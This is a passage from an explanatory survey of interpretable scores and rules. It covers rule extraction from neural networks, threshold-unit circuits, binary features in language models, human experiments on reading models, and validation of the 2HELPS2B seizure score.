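Spam data pose a different difficulty because many weak signals each add a little. SLIM's best score there used 34 of the 57 features. A five-feature limit would work badly on such data, even though the model is still a weighted sum.

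Jung and colleagues tested only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve with the given features. They left out tasks such as recognising images from pixels, so their average does not cover data of that kind. Their comparison also left out boosted trees, which are often the strongest choice for tables, and it predates tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. The gap between a five-feature rule and the best available model could well be wider than five points today, particularly on data with strong interactions between features.

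In recent work on hospital records, AgentScore's small checklists nearly matched ordinary logistic regression on average.

A better feature can also close the gap. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) predicted which stretches of mouse DNA are the first to regain a gene-silencing mark. Models limited to 800 yes-or-no features, each stating whether a given position holds a given one of the four DNA letters, reached an area under the ROC curve of only 0.64. A model using one numeric feature, the density of places where a C is followed by a G, reached 0.84, and the best models with ten features did slightly better, at 0.87.

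## Experiments on neural networks made of threshold units

A single score cannot represent XOR ("exactly one of A and B"), but two scores feeding into a third can. The first computes "A or B" and the second computes "A and B". The third adds 1 point if the first gives a yes, subtracts 1 if the second does, and outputs yes if the total is at least 1. All three scores are short rules.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. If the inputs are 0 or 1 and the function is a step, which outputs 1 when the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise, the unit is a thresholded score. The tests for OR, AND, M-of-N and decision lists therefore apply to every unit in such a network. Most networks use smoother functions, so researchers who want to read rules from a network treat its units as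 steps, swap in steps after training, or train with steps from the start.

### Reading M-of-N rules from a trained network

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started with textbook rules about DNA, built a network with units that stood for those rules, and trained it on examples to correct the rules. To extract the corrected rules from the network, they assumed that every unit outputs nearly 0 or nearly 1, and that training does not change what a unit stands for.

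The usual method at the time searched for every group of inputs whose weights are enough to switch a unit on, and wrote an AND for each group. The number of groups can double with each added input, and the list can hide a simple pattern. In one example, four ANDs amount to "at least three of B, C, D and not-E". Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, looks for such patterns directly:

1. Group the inputs that have similar weights.
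2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that make no difference to the unit's output.
4. Retrain the biases, with the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Where possible, restate it as a few rules without weights.

Their worked example is a unit with three inputs of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, and two large weights add up to 12.2. The unit's threshold lies between these totals, so the four inputs with small weights never affect the output, and the unit is a 2-of-3 rule over the other three.

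They tested the method on two DNA tasks. The first, using 106 sequences, was to recognise promoters, the places where a cell begins to read a gene. The second, using 1,000 sequences, was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out. On promoters, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than rules from three programs that learn rules directly. On splice junctions, the extracted rules, the network and the two rule-learning programs that could handle the task did not differ significantly in accuracy.

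*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement with the truth, from fidelity, which is agreement with the network. On the training examples, the MofN rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the search over groups. But when the network was wrong, the MofN rules reproduced its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. This helps someone who wants good predictions, but it makes the rules a poor tool for finding the network's mistakes.

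For promoters, the search over groups produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The MofN rules from a network trained on all the promoter data fit on nine lines, while the network had about 3,000 links. Five of the nine lines still have weights. One of these requires more than 10 points, from four DNA letters worth 3.0 each and two worth 1.8 each. It is equivalent to "all four of the first group, or three of them and at least one of the second", because all four give 12 points and three plus one give 10.8, but two of the first group with both of the second give only 9.6. The other four weighted lines have three or four different weights each, some of them negative, and are harder to restate.

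Towell and Shavlik also tried an artificial problem in which the answer is yes when exactly two of six conditions hold. No single score can compute this, because making one more condition true can turn a no into a yes or a yes into a no. An OR of ANDs needs 15 alternatives of six conditions each. Two M-of-N rules are enough, one requiring that at least two conditions hold and the other that at least three do not hold together. Whenever the network learned the problem, MofN extracted the correct rules. But the network failed to fit its training data for seven of the 15 faulty sets of starting rules they tried.

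The method works best when units have names and outputs close to 0 or 1, but networks trained from random weights usually lack such units. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) revived M-of-N extraction for image networks. Units in these networks have continuous outputs, so the method first sets a cut-off for each unit to turn its output into a yes or no.

### Compiling a whole network

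Shi and colleagues translated whole networks exactly, whereas extraction by grouping weights is approximate. They trained small networks, each to tell two digits apart, on the same 256-pixel images as their single threshold unit, then replaced the smooth activation functions with step functions. They turned each unit into a decision diagram, connected the diagrams in the same way as the units, and compiled the result into a single sentential decision diagram, a more general kind of decision diagram. It matches the network's output on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

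Their network for telling 0 from 1 correctly classified 98.74% of test images, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes. For one image of a 0, the smallest sufficient set was three white pixels. When the researchers filled in the other 253 pixels to make the image look like a 1, the network still classified it as a 0.

The diagram also showed which pixels never affect the output. Some of them form a block near the middle of the image. These have no effect because only one unit in the second layer depends on them, and that unit's output can never change the final unit's output.

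Shi and colleagues then trained two networks of the same design to tell 1 from 2, starting from different random weights. They measured robustness as the number of pixels that must change before the verdict does:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Pixel changes needed, average over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Pixel changes needed, most robust image | 27 | 13 |
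| Pixel changes needed, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |

The two networks' accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, but their average robustness over all images differs by a factor of three. Almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ images are noise, and the difference is smaller on real digits. Even so, changing a single pixel flipped Network 2's classification of some test images. Network 2 also has the smaller diagram, so choosing the network that is simpler to describe would have meant choosing the less robust one.

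Tang and colleagues measured robustness only on sample images, because they thought the average over all possible images had little practical use. Across ten small networks for telling 0 from 1, average robustness ranged from 1.83 to 7.87 pixel changes.

### Training units to be simple

Elser and Lal train networks whose units are simple from the start. Most training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce error. A step function provides no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves its output unchanged.

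Elser and Lal instead treat training as a search for values that satisfy two sets of constraints. Each unit gets a separate copy of its weights, inputs and output for every training example. The first set requires each copy to obey the threshold rule with a margin. The second requires the copies to agree, so that a unit has the same weights for every example and its output equals the input that later units receive from it. The program repeatedly adjusts the copies to reduce the gap between values that satisfy the first set and values that satisfy the second. When the gap is zero, the network fits the training data exactly.

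Most experiments use a minimum relative margin of 1/√3. By the margin theorem, a unit trained on varied enough inputs can then only copy or negate one input, compute the AND or OR of two, or take the majority of three.

One small test used the multiplication table for numbers from 0 to 3, with two binary digits for each factor and four for the product. The method used the table's 16 rows to find a circuit with eight ANDs and one OR, plus three units that only copy a value. An exhaustive search found that the smallest circuit of two-input ANDs and ORs has eight gates, not counting negations. One gate in the learned circuit computes the last digit of the product as the AND of the factors' last digits, so the product is odd only when both factors are.

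#### Recovering circuits from examples

The main test used two random circuits with five layers, each mapping 32 bits to 32 bits. On average, half of the gates copy a bit. The others are ANDs and ORs in one circuit and majorities of three in the other, with random negations. The program had to work out the wiring from only pairs of input and output strings.

With 128 examples, accuracy on new strings stayed well below 100%. With 256 or more it rose towards 100%, although there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Elser and Lal estimate where the change should happen:

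- Each unit has 33 possible inputs, counting the constant. It can use one of them (66 ways, with negation) or three (43,648 ways). For 160 units, choosing a circuit therefore takes about 2,467 bits of information.
- Many of these circuits are the same function in disguise, since reordering the units within a layer or negating a unit's inputs and output together changes nothing. This removes at least 599 bits and leaves about 1,868.
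- An example's output supplies about 10.6 bits for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 for the majority circuit.

Dividing gives about 176 examples for the first circuit and 132 for the second, in line with the change between 128 and 256.

The comparison was with a standard network trained by gradient descent. With 256 examples of the majority circuit, it got every training bit right but only 74% of the bits in new strings, and it almost never got a whole output string right. Elser and Lal also tried gradient-trained networks that more closely resemble threshold units. With 512 examples, a network with ordinary weights and hidden units that output 0 or 1 got 85% of test bits right, and one that also restricted the weights to equal size got only 66%. They ran each of these variants only once, and they did not test networks designed to learn logic gates by gradient descent.

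Gradient descent did better on a simpler pattern, Rule 30, which updates a row of cells. Each cell's next value is the XOR of its left neighbour with "this cell or its right neighbour". With a penalty that favours few large weights, gradient descent recovered the rule from between 96 and 160 examples, depending on the run, while Elser and Lal's method needed about 96. When the examples covered two updates at once, gradient descent had trouble fitting even the training data. A version that kept only each unit's three largest weights after every step failed even on one update, getting at most 66% of training bits right. Sparse units alone therefore do not explain the success of Elser and Lal's method.

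These tests suit the method because their data come from circuits made of exactly the gates that the margin allows, which is usually not true of real data. When Elser and Lal trained a network to represent 1,024 images of handwritten 4s with 16 typical shapes, no exact solution existed. The best approximate solution matched 81.0% of the pixels, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary clustering method.

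### A readable unit does not make a readable network

A person can read each of the 160 units in the recovered circuits in a few words without knowing what the network computes. Each unit can combine three outputs from the layer below, so after five layers an output bit can depend on all 32 input bits. Networks of simple units can be arbitrarily complex, because a large enough network of ANDs, ORs and negations can compute any yes-or-no function. As Elser and Lal point out, a large margin moves the complexity from the weights into the wiring.

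Three training runs on the same data gave three completely different circuits for the same function. In the Rule 30 network, the units for one cell follow the usual formula, while those for another cell compute the same rule as a majority of three intermediate results. The weights also become harder to read in the higher layers, because when two units always have the same output, a later unit can split its weight between them in any proportion. A majority of three inputs can then look like a function of four.

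Translating the network into one formula does not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues' ten digit-recognition networks are tiny, with two small layers of units before the output, yet the translation gave circuits of about 1,600 to 5,000 gates, and checking robustness took between 53 minutes and two hours per network. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method for turning a whole network into a list of rules with the same accuracy. The list is generally long, though the first few rules account for most of the accuracy. So a person can often read a useful approximation of a network, but an exact description may be readable only by a computer.

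### Binary features in language models

Language models have no built-in list of yes-or-no features. Each layer represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers look for clearer features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the layer's numbers from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

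These features have strengths, and a feature that is easy to describe when strong may respond to unrelated text when weak. The strengths also prevent the weights from being read as a rule about which features are present. Suppose a unit gives three features a weight of 1 each and has a threshold of 1.5. If the features are 0 or 1, the unit switches on when at least two of the three are present, which is a 2-of-3 rule. If they have strengths, two features at 0.5 each do not switch it on, but a single feature at 2.0 does.

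Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried forcing every feature to be 0 or 1 in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, using two small language models of 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each feature by having another language model write a description of it from examples, then use the description to judge where the feature was active.

Averaged over features, the binary versions scored as well as or better than the ordinary ones, but they rebuilt the original numbers less accurately, and putting them into the language model damaged its predictions more. They also had more frequently active features with no clear meaning. One was active on more than half of all text pieces, while no ordinary feature was active on more than a tenth. When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active, the ordinary versions scored slightly better. The researchers suspect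 that information once held in weak activations moved into these frequent, meaningless features.

#### Interference between features

A model can hold more features than a layer has numbers (its dimensions) by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, a unit could not read a feature exactly even if every feature were exactly 0 or 1. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions a layer needs for threshold units to compute AND, OR and M-of-N reliably on such features.

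The model has m possible features, each with a random direction in d dimensions. When k of them are active, the layer holds the sum of their directions. A unit that measures one feature gets about 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, plus interference of typical size σ = √(k/d). If 32 of a million features are active, the largest interference is about 4.75σ among the inactive features and 1.86σ among the active ones.

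Now suppose the layer must compute the AND of every pair of features correctly. The hardest pairs to reject have one active feature, and their total can reach 1 + (1.86 + 4.75)σ. The hardest pairs to accept have both features active, and their total can fall to 2 − (2 × 1.86)σ. A threshold can separate the two cases only if 10.34σ is less than 1, which requires about 3,400 dimensions. The best threshold is above the midpoint of 1.5, because inactive features are far more numerous and cause larger errors. A threshold of exactly 1.5 would require 5,600 dimensions.

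The same calculation gives these approximate figures for other rules:

| Rule, for every choice of features | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| One feature is active | 1,400 |
| AND of two | 3,400 |
| AND of three | 6,300 |
| OR of two | 8,300 |
| 2-of-3 | 12,600 |

A rule that is short to write can therefore need many dimensions to compute in superposition. By Li and colleagues' formula, computing a majority of r features needs r² times as many dimensions as detecting one feature.

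A small change in the threshold can determine whether the layer works. Li and colleagues simulated a layer with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion. Every AND was correct in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with a threshold of about 1.6, but in only two with a threshold of 1.5.

These results hold for features active at random. If someone who knows the directions can choose which features are active, the interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k, and the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k². A unit that behaves as an AND on ordinary text could therefore fail on text chosen to cause errors. Li and colleagues also assume random directions, and it is not known whether the same formulas hold for the directions a real model learns.

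Adding layers makes the problem harder. If 32 features are active, the AND of each of their 496 pairs is true. A later layer that needs all these ANDs must hold 496 active features instead of 32, which increases interference.

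## Experiments with people who read scores and rules

A score that equals a short rule may still be hard to read, and only experiments can show whether people read it correctly. Researchers split readability into tasks they can measure. For the clinic's heart-check score, the tasks would be:

- predicting the output: say whether the score invites a smoker of 62 with normal blood pressure
- explaining a verdict: name the conditions that settled it, or a change that would reverse it
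- noticing a wrong verdict: spot a patient for whom the score's advice makes no sense
- deciding better: choose whom to invite more accurately with the score than without it

People who do well on one of these tasks often do badly on another.

### Apartment prices with two or eight features

The largest experiments on reading linear models found that seeing a model's weights can help people predict its output but can also make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of them (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and people either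 saw its weights or saw only its prediction. The visible weights included $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

The two-feature and eight-feature models had the same weights for bathrooms and area. Their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were identical for every apartment but one. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came from how the models were presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The last two apartments were unusual because they had one bedroom but two and three bathrooms, respectively. The model priced the three-bathroom apartment $700,000 higher than a one-bathroom apartment of the same size, which is far too much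 for a home with one bedroom.

People who saw two features and their weights predicted the model's output best. People who saw eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights.

On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, which were less accurate on average than the model's. Still, people who saw any version of the model gave more accurate estimates than people who saw none. But on the apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model gave the best estimates.

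On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. The later experiments tested how far this result holds:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on catching mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | worse |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten, close to typical American ones | worse |
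| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before they saw the model | no difference |
| 4 | 800 | two features only; half the people saw a warning beside each odd apartment | worse without the warning, no difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights draw attention away from the apartment. The third and fourth experiments fit this, since once people had looked at each apartment first or had read a warning, they caught mistakes equally well with or without the weights. The researchers also considered anchoring, because in the first two experiments people had just written down their guess of the model's output, and those who could see the weights guessed high. The effect remained when the fourth experiment dropped that step, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

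These participants were not experts, and they estimated a price instead of reading a verdict. The results still suggest that, as a simple precaution, clinics could have doctors form their own view of a patient before adding up the points.

### Working a model out by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to compute a model's answer for a set of input values, then its answer after a small change to one of them. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks, trained on artificial data with two to five inputs. Half the correct answers were yes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

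| Model | Correct output, out of 930 | Correct after a change, out of 930 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

The regression's poor result is weak evidence about scoring systems, because the regression required much harder arithmetic. In one example, people had to multiply numbers such as −218 by weights such as 0.2 and −0.09, add five products and a constant, and then calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)). The last step was unnecessary, since its result exceeds 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero.

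A tree has an advantage over a regression, even when the regression uses small points, because its reader answers only the questions on one path instead of using every weight. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer needs to run each model on each input. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. The count also varies within one tree. An example in the paper needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another.

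Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared decision trees with linear weights in a study of 340 people. Participants predicted a neural network's verdicts about wines or mushrooms described by six measurements. Some got a small decision tree that approximated the network, some a linear formula, and some a mixture of the two. Each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of cases. Participants saw the explanation on some trials and relied on memory on others.

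With the tree in view, people predicted 74.8% of the wine verdicts and 78.7% of the mushroom verdicts. From memory, both figures fell to 63.9%. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. They did better than the tree group on wines from memory (72.3%), but worse on mushrooms with the explanations in view (65.6%). The researchers point out that the mushroom data have more nonlinear patterns, which suit a tree.

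They had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud, and the students' remarks suggest why people remember weights. Some students multiplied and added roughly, skipping the small terms. Others ignored the sizes of the weights and remembered only which measurements pushed towards which answer. The second method is close to a tally, and a few plus or minus signs are easier to remember than a tree's cut-offs. One student remembered a tree's cut-off of 0.72 as 0.56.

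Participants also had to change one measurement to flip the network's prediction. On wines, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with the tree 26.8%. On mushrooms, there was no significant difference. The task was hard partly because the explanations only approximated the network, so a change that flipped an explanation's prediction might not flip the network's. This mismatch can't occur when the score is itself the model.

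The figures probably make both forms look better than they are, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a short test on how to read the display.

*AtomEx* (2026) is the only one of these studies to test whole-number points. It uses a scorecard to approximate each of three image classifiers. Coloured groups mark parts of a photo, each group earns points if it covers enough of the photo, and the scorecard's answer is yes when the total reaches a threshold. Thirty people studied each scorecard with six solved examples, then predicted the classifier's answer on eight new photos without being told what the classifier detects.

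Participants were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for perfect use of the scorecards. The sums were easy, so participants probably struggled to judge which groups a new photo contained and whether each covered enough of it. They did well on photos of the target object (79.3%) and about as well as guessing when the scorecard and the classifier both gave the answer no (53.3% for look-alikes, 45.6% for other objects). They may have worked out what the object was and answered yes to anything like it. The study had no comparison group without a scorecard, so it cannot show how much the points helped.

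A medical score avoids most of this problem, because items such as "age 60 or over" need no judgement. When an item does need judgement, such as whether the edge of a lesion is "obscured", a reader can add the points correctly and still get the wrong total.

### Length and form of rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the rules themselves. To keep participants from relying on prior knowledge, they invented aliens with food preferences or illnesses and wrote rules that matched conditions such as "rainy and grumpy" to foods or medicines. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a given one, or said whether changing a condition would change the answer. Of 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions.

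The experiments changed three properties of the rules, and the cost in time differed a lot:

| Change | Extra time per correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line (rules had 2, 5 or 10) | about 1 second |
| One more item in each line's answer | about 2 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept (1, 3 or 5) | about 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1 to 2 seconds, not significant |

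A newly defined concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the combination had its own name and line than when it was written out wherever it occurred. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy before speed. "What if" questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions in five of the six experiments, and people got more of them wrong.

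A short rule that replaces a score can also contain an intermediate result that the reader has to work out first, much like a defined concept. In the rule for CHADS₂ at its usual threshold, "an earlier stroke, or at least two of the other four", that result is the count inside the OR. Lage and colleagues used no counting rules, so it is unknown whether a count slows readers by one second or six.

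The layout of a rule also matters. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared several layouts in a credit-scoring task. According to Lage and colleagues, participants preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their verdicts, like the clinic's table of eight kinds of patient. This layout works for three features, but a full table for six has 64 rows.

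When a score gives different points to different ranges of a measurement, how the points rise and fall may matter more than how many there are. Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, showed 57 people plots from additive models, which add up one curve per feature. Across 144 plots, a simple model based on the number of peaks and dips in a curve predicted the mental effort people reported. A scorecard with ranges is such a curve drawn in steps, so points that only rise with age should be easier to follow than points that rise, fall and rise again.

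### Predicting well without knowing the rule

People can predict a model's output without being able to describe the rule it follows. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict an AI's decisions about time series, with explanations whose correctness the researchers set at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants then described the AI's rule in their own words. With fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Of these, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern.

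With explanations that were 85% correct, only 8 of the 17 people who stated the right rule predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly. The paper cautions that an abstract rule is hard to put into a few sentences and that short answers are hard to grade. Even so, about half of the people who predicted well with correct explanations did not state the right rule, which a test of prediction alone would not have shown. The doctors who put the sleep apnea score into words left out one group of women, though they could presumably add its points correctly.

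Ratings are weaker evidence than either test. In *AtomEx*, people's confidence was almost unrelated to how often they were right (a rank correlation of 0.07). In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model with hidden ones, but followed both equally. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that people found a chart, or a list of risk factors with percentages, more useful than raw rule output for the same patients. People preferred the tidier displays, but this does not show that they understood the prediction better.

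### The same function as points and as a rule

There seems to be no published experiment that tests whether a short rule is easier to read than the score it equals by giving people both and comparing their performance. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared a tree with a linear formula, but the two approximated the same network in different ways, so they often gave different answers.

The closest experiment is in *How Simple Can It Get?*, which showed 36 people several simplified forms of two fitted formulas, one for loan default and one for online fraud. The forms of each included a pruned formula, a scorecard, a tally (an M-of-N rule) and a sentence that lists which inputs are high or low when the risk is high.

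People rated all three simplified forms easier than the formula. They correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions about how a given condition affects the prediction, so these questions were too easy to separate the forms. When asked which form they would use, 14 people with a background in finance or risk chose the sentence in 57% of cases and a point-based form (the scorecard or the tally) in 29%. Twenty AI researchers chose a point-based form in 72% of cases and the sentence in 18%. These figures do not show whether people preferred the scorecard or the tally.

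The forms also classify some borrowers differently. The loan scorecard gives 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points and flags a borrower at 11, while the tally requires six of the seven conditions. The scorecard therefore flags a borrower who meets both 5-point conditions and any other, even if that borrower meets only three conditions in total. Of the 128 possible combinations, the scorecard flags 39 and the tally flags only 8 of those, so they differ on 31. The sentence is even harder to interpret because it reads like an AND of seven conditions, but the classifier behind it multiplies and divides the actual values.

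*AtomEx* would have been a good place for the missing comparison, since all three of its scorecards have a short equivalent rule:

| Classifier | Points | Needed | Equivalent rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie chicken | 4, 4, 4, 3, 1 | 4 | any 4-point group, or both of the others | 56.7% |
| Beagle | 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | the 5-point group and any other, or any three of the others | 65.0% |
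| School bus | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | two groups, at least one worth 4 points, or all three 2-point groups | 59.6% |

Participants saw only the points. A new experiment could show half the participants the points and the other half the equivalent rules. It could also add a score with points of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 8, whose shortest OR of ANDs has five alternatives. My untested guesses are that the rules should help most when they are shortest, and that people might do better with the points on this added score.

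### Seven items in memory

Ustun and Rudin, among others, justify small scores by citing the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. It does not follow that a score should have at most seven features, because Miller's claim is about what people can keep in mind at once.

An item in Miller's sense can contain several smaller pieces. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The name CHADS₂ similarly groups five conditions into one word, and the subscript 2 is a reminder that stroke counts double. Such grouping helps when people already know the group, but the newly invented concepts in Lage and colleagues' experiments slowed participants down.

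A person using a printed score does not need to remember its features. They read each line and add its points, so they only have to remember the running total. A seventeen-line score takes longer than a five-line one and gives more chances for a mistake, but it does not need more memory. If each line had a 2% chance of a mistake, the share of people making at least one would rise steadily with length, from 10% at five lines to 13% at seven and 29% at seventeen, with no jump at seven.

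The experiments do not show a sharp drop in performance at a particular size. Lage and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy across rules of two, five and ten lines when the rules were on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that eight visible weights were harder to use than two, but they tested no sizes in between, so their result does not show where a limit might be.

Memory does matter when people can't see the score, but the number of features is a poor guide to how hard the score is to use from memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested formulas with three or six weights and trees two or three levels deep, and the larger versions were not significantly harder. The form of the model did matter. People were less accurate when they had to recall a tree, but showed no detectable loss when they had to recall weights. All of these models used at most six measurements, so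 the results don't show what happens beyond seven.

### Taking points for importance or for causes

A condition with more points on a scorecard does not always matter more to the verdict, though people who read the scorecard may assume it does. The fraud scorecard in *How Simple Can It Get?* gives 5 points for a high count of users sharing an internet address, 2 for a high count sharing a device, 1 for the customer's recorded sex and 1 for a low purchase value. It flags fraud at 8 or more of the 9 possible points. A customer can reach only 4 points without the address condition and only 7 without the device condition, so a flag requires both, and they play the same part in the verdict.

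The two 1-point conditions are also misleading. Their exponents in the fitted formula are about a fiftieth of the largest one, but the method gives every remaining feature at least one point. A customer needs at least one of them to reach the threshold of 8, so the recorded sex can decide whether the customer is flagged. The equivalent rule, "both sharing conditions and at least one of the other two", makes this plain.

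Correlated features can cause a different misreading. The eight-feature apartment model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because that number overlaps with the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may have found this weight confusing or thought it a mistake, and so followed the model less closely.

The loan scorecard has the same trouble with its two largest conditions. It gives 5 points when the lender has received a lot of interest and 5 when the total payment is low. Interest is part of the total payment, so the two amounts usually rise together, and the pair of conditions mostly picks out borrowers whose payments have gone largely to interest. Someone who reads the interest condition alone might conclude that paying interest leads to default. The card also adds a point for a high income, which doesn't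 mean that earning less would reduce the risk of default.

How often people draw such conclusions from a scorecard is an open question. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) describes an experiment that could be adapted to study it. The experiment compares what people believe about causes after seeing an AI's prediction with an explanation of the form "if this feature had been different, the prediction would have changed", after seeing the prediction alone, and without any mention of an AI. It also measures how well people think each feature predicts the outcome, to separate beliefs about causes from beliefs about prediction. A version for scores could show people the points, the equivalent rule or only the verdict, and then ask what would happen if a patient changed one of the features.

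## Scores in daily use

Staff in hospitals and courts have to collect a score's inputs, add the points and decide whether to follow the result, whereas participants in an experiment get the inputs already filled in. Researchers have studied these steps for a seizure score, a risk score used in American bail decisions, and the early warning scores that nurses work out at the bedside.

### A seizure score and its cut-offs

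2HELPS2B estimates the chance that a hospital patient will have a seizure that shows on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Many of these seizures cause no visible movement, so doctors find them only by keeping the patient on an EEG, which is expensive. RiskSLIM produced the score from 5,427 recordings with 87 variables. Its name lists its six items:

| Letters | Finding | Points |
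|---|---|---|
| 2H | a repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| E | isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| L | a repeating pattern on one side of the brain, or separate ones on both sides | 1 |
| P | extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of an L pattern | 1 |
| S | an earlier seizure, including a recent suspected one | 1 |
| 2B | brief rhythmic bursts, under ten seconds long | 2 |

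Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, tested it on 2,111 new patients at six hospital centres:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Seizures, original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Seizures, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

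The calibration error was 4.0% on the new patients and 2.7% on the original ones, a difference that could be chance. The area under the ROC curve was 0.80, against 0.82 on the original patients. This is a good result because the seizure rate at each total changed little, even though seizures were much more common among the new patients (22.3%, against 13.5%). At a total of 2, the seizure rate was 34% in both groups, but the printed table gives 27%, so the table was already too low for that total when the score was new.

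These totals used findings from the whole recording, which a doctor does not have at the start. Struck and colleagues therefore recalculated the score from the first hour alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour, and divided the totals into three groups:

| Total | Equivalent rule | Patients | Later seizures | Monitoring advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the findings | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour |
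| 1 | exactly one of H, E, L and S, without P or B | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours |
| 2 or more | B, or P, or any two of H, E, L and S | 310 | 26.6% | at least 24 hours |

The rule for 2 or more is shorter than the points suggest because P counts only when it sits on an L pattern, so a patient with P always has at least 2 points. For the same reason, P never affects whether the total reaches 1. Of the 48 possible combinations of the six items, one gives a total of 0, four give 1 and 43 give 2 or more, yet four patients in five had a total of 0 or 1.

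A total of 0 means that none of the findings is present, but it does not rule out a seizure, since about one in 32 patients who scored 0 had one within 72 hours. The researchers treated findings missing from the records as absent, so some zeros may reflect incomplete notes.

The advised hours are meant to leave a remaining risk below 5%. A hospital that wanted the risk below 2% would need 3.3 hours at a total of 0, 29 hours at 1, and 30.3 hours at 2 or more. The cut-off between 1 and 2 would then make almost no difference to the hours needed.

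#### Shorter recordings in Texas

Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, describe what happened when a Texas hospital group added the score to its EEG reports. From January 2025, a template in the electronic record gave the total, the seizure risk and the advised hours. For patients with totals up to 2, the average monitoring time changed as follows:

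| Total | Advised | Before | After |
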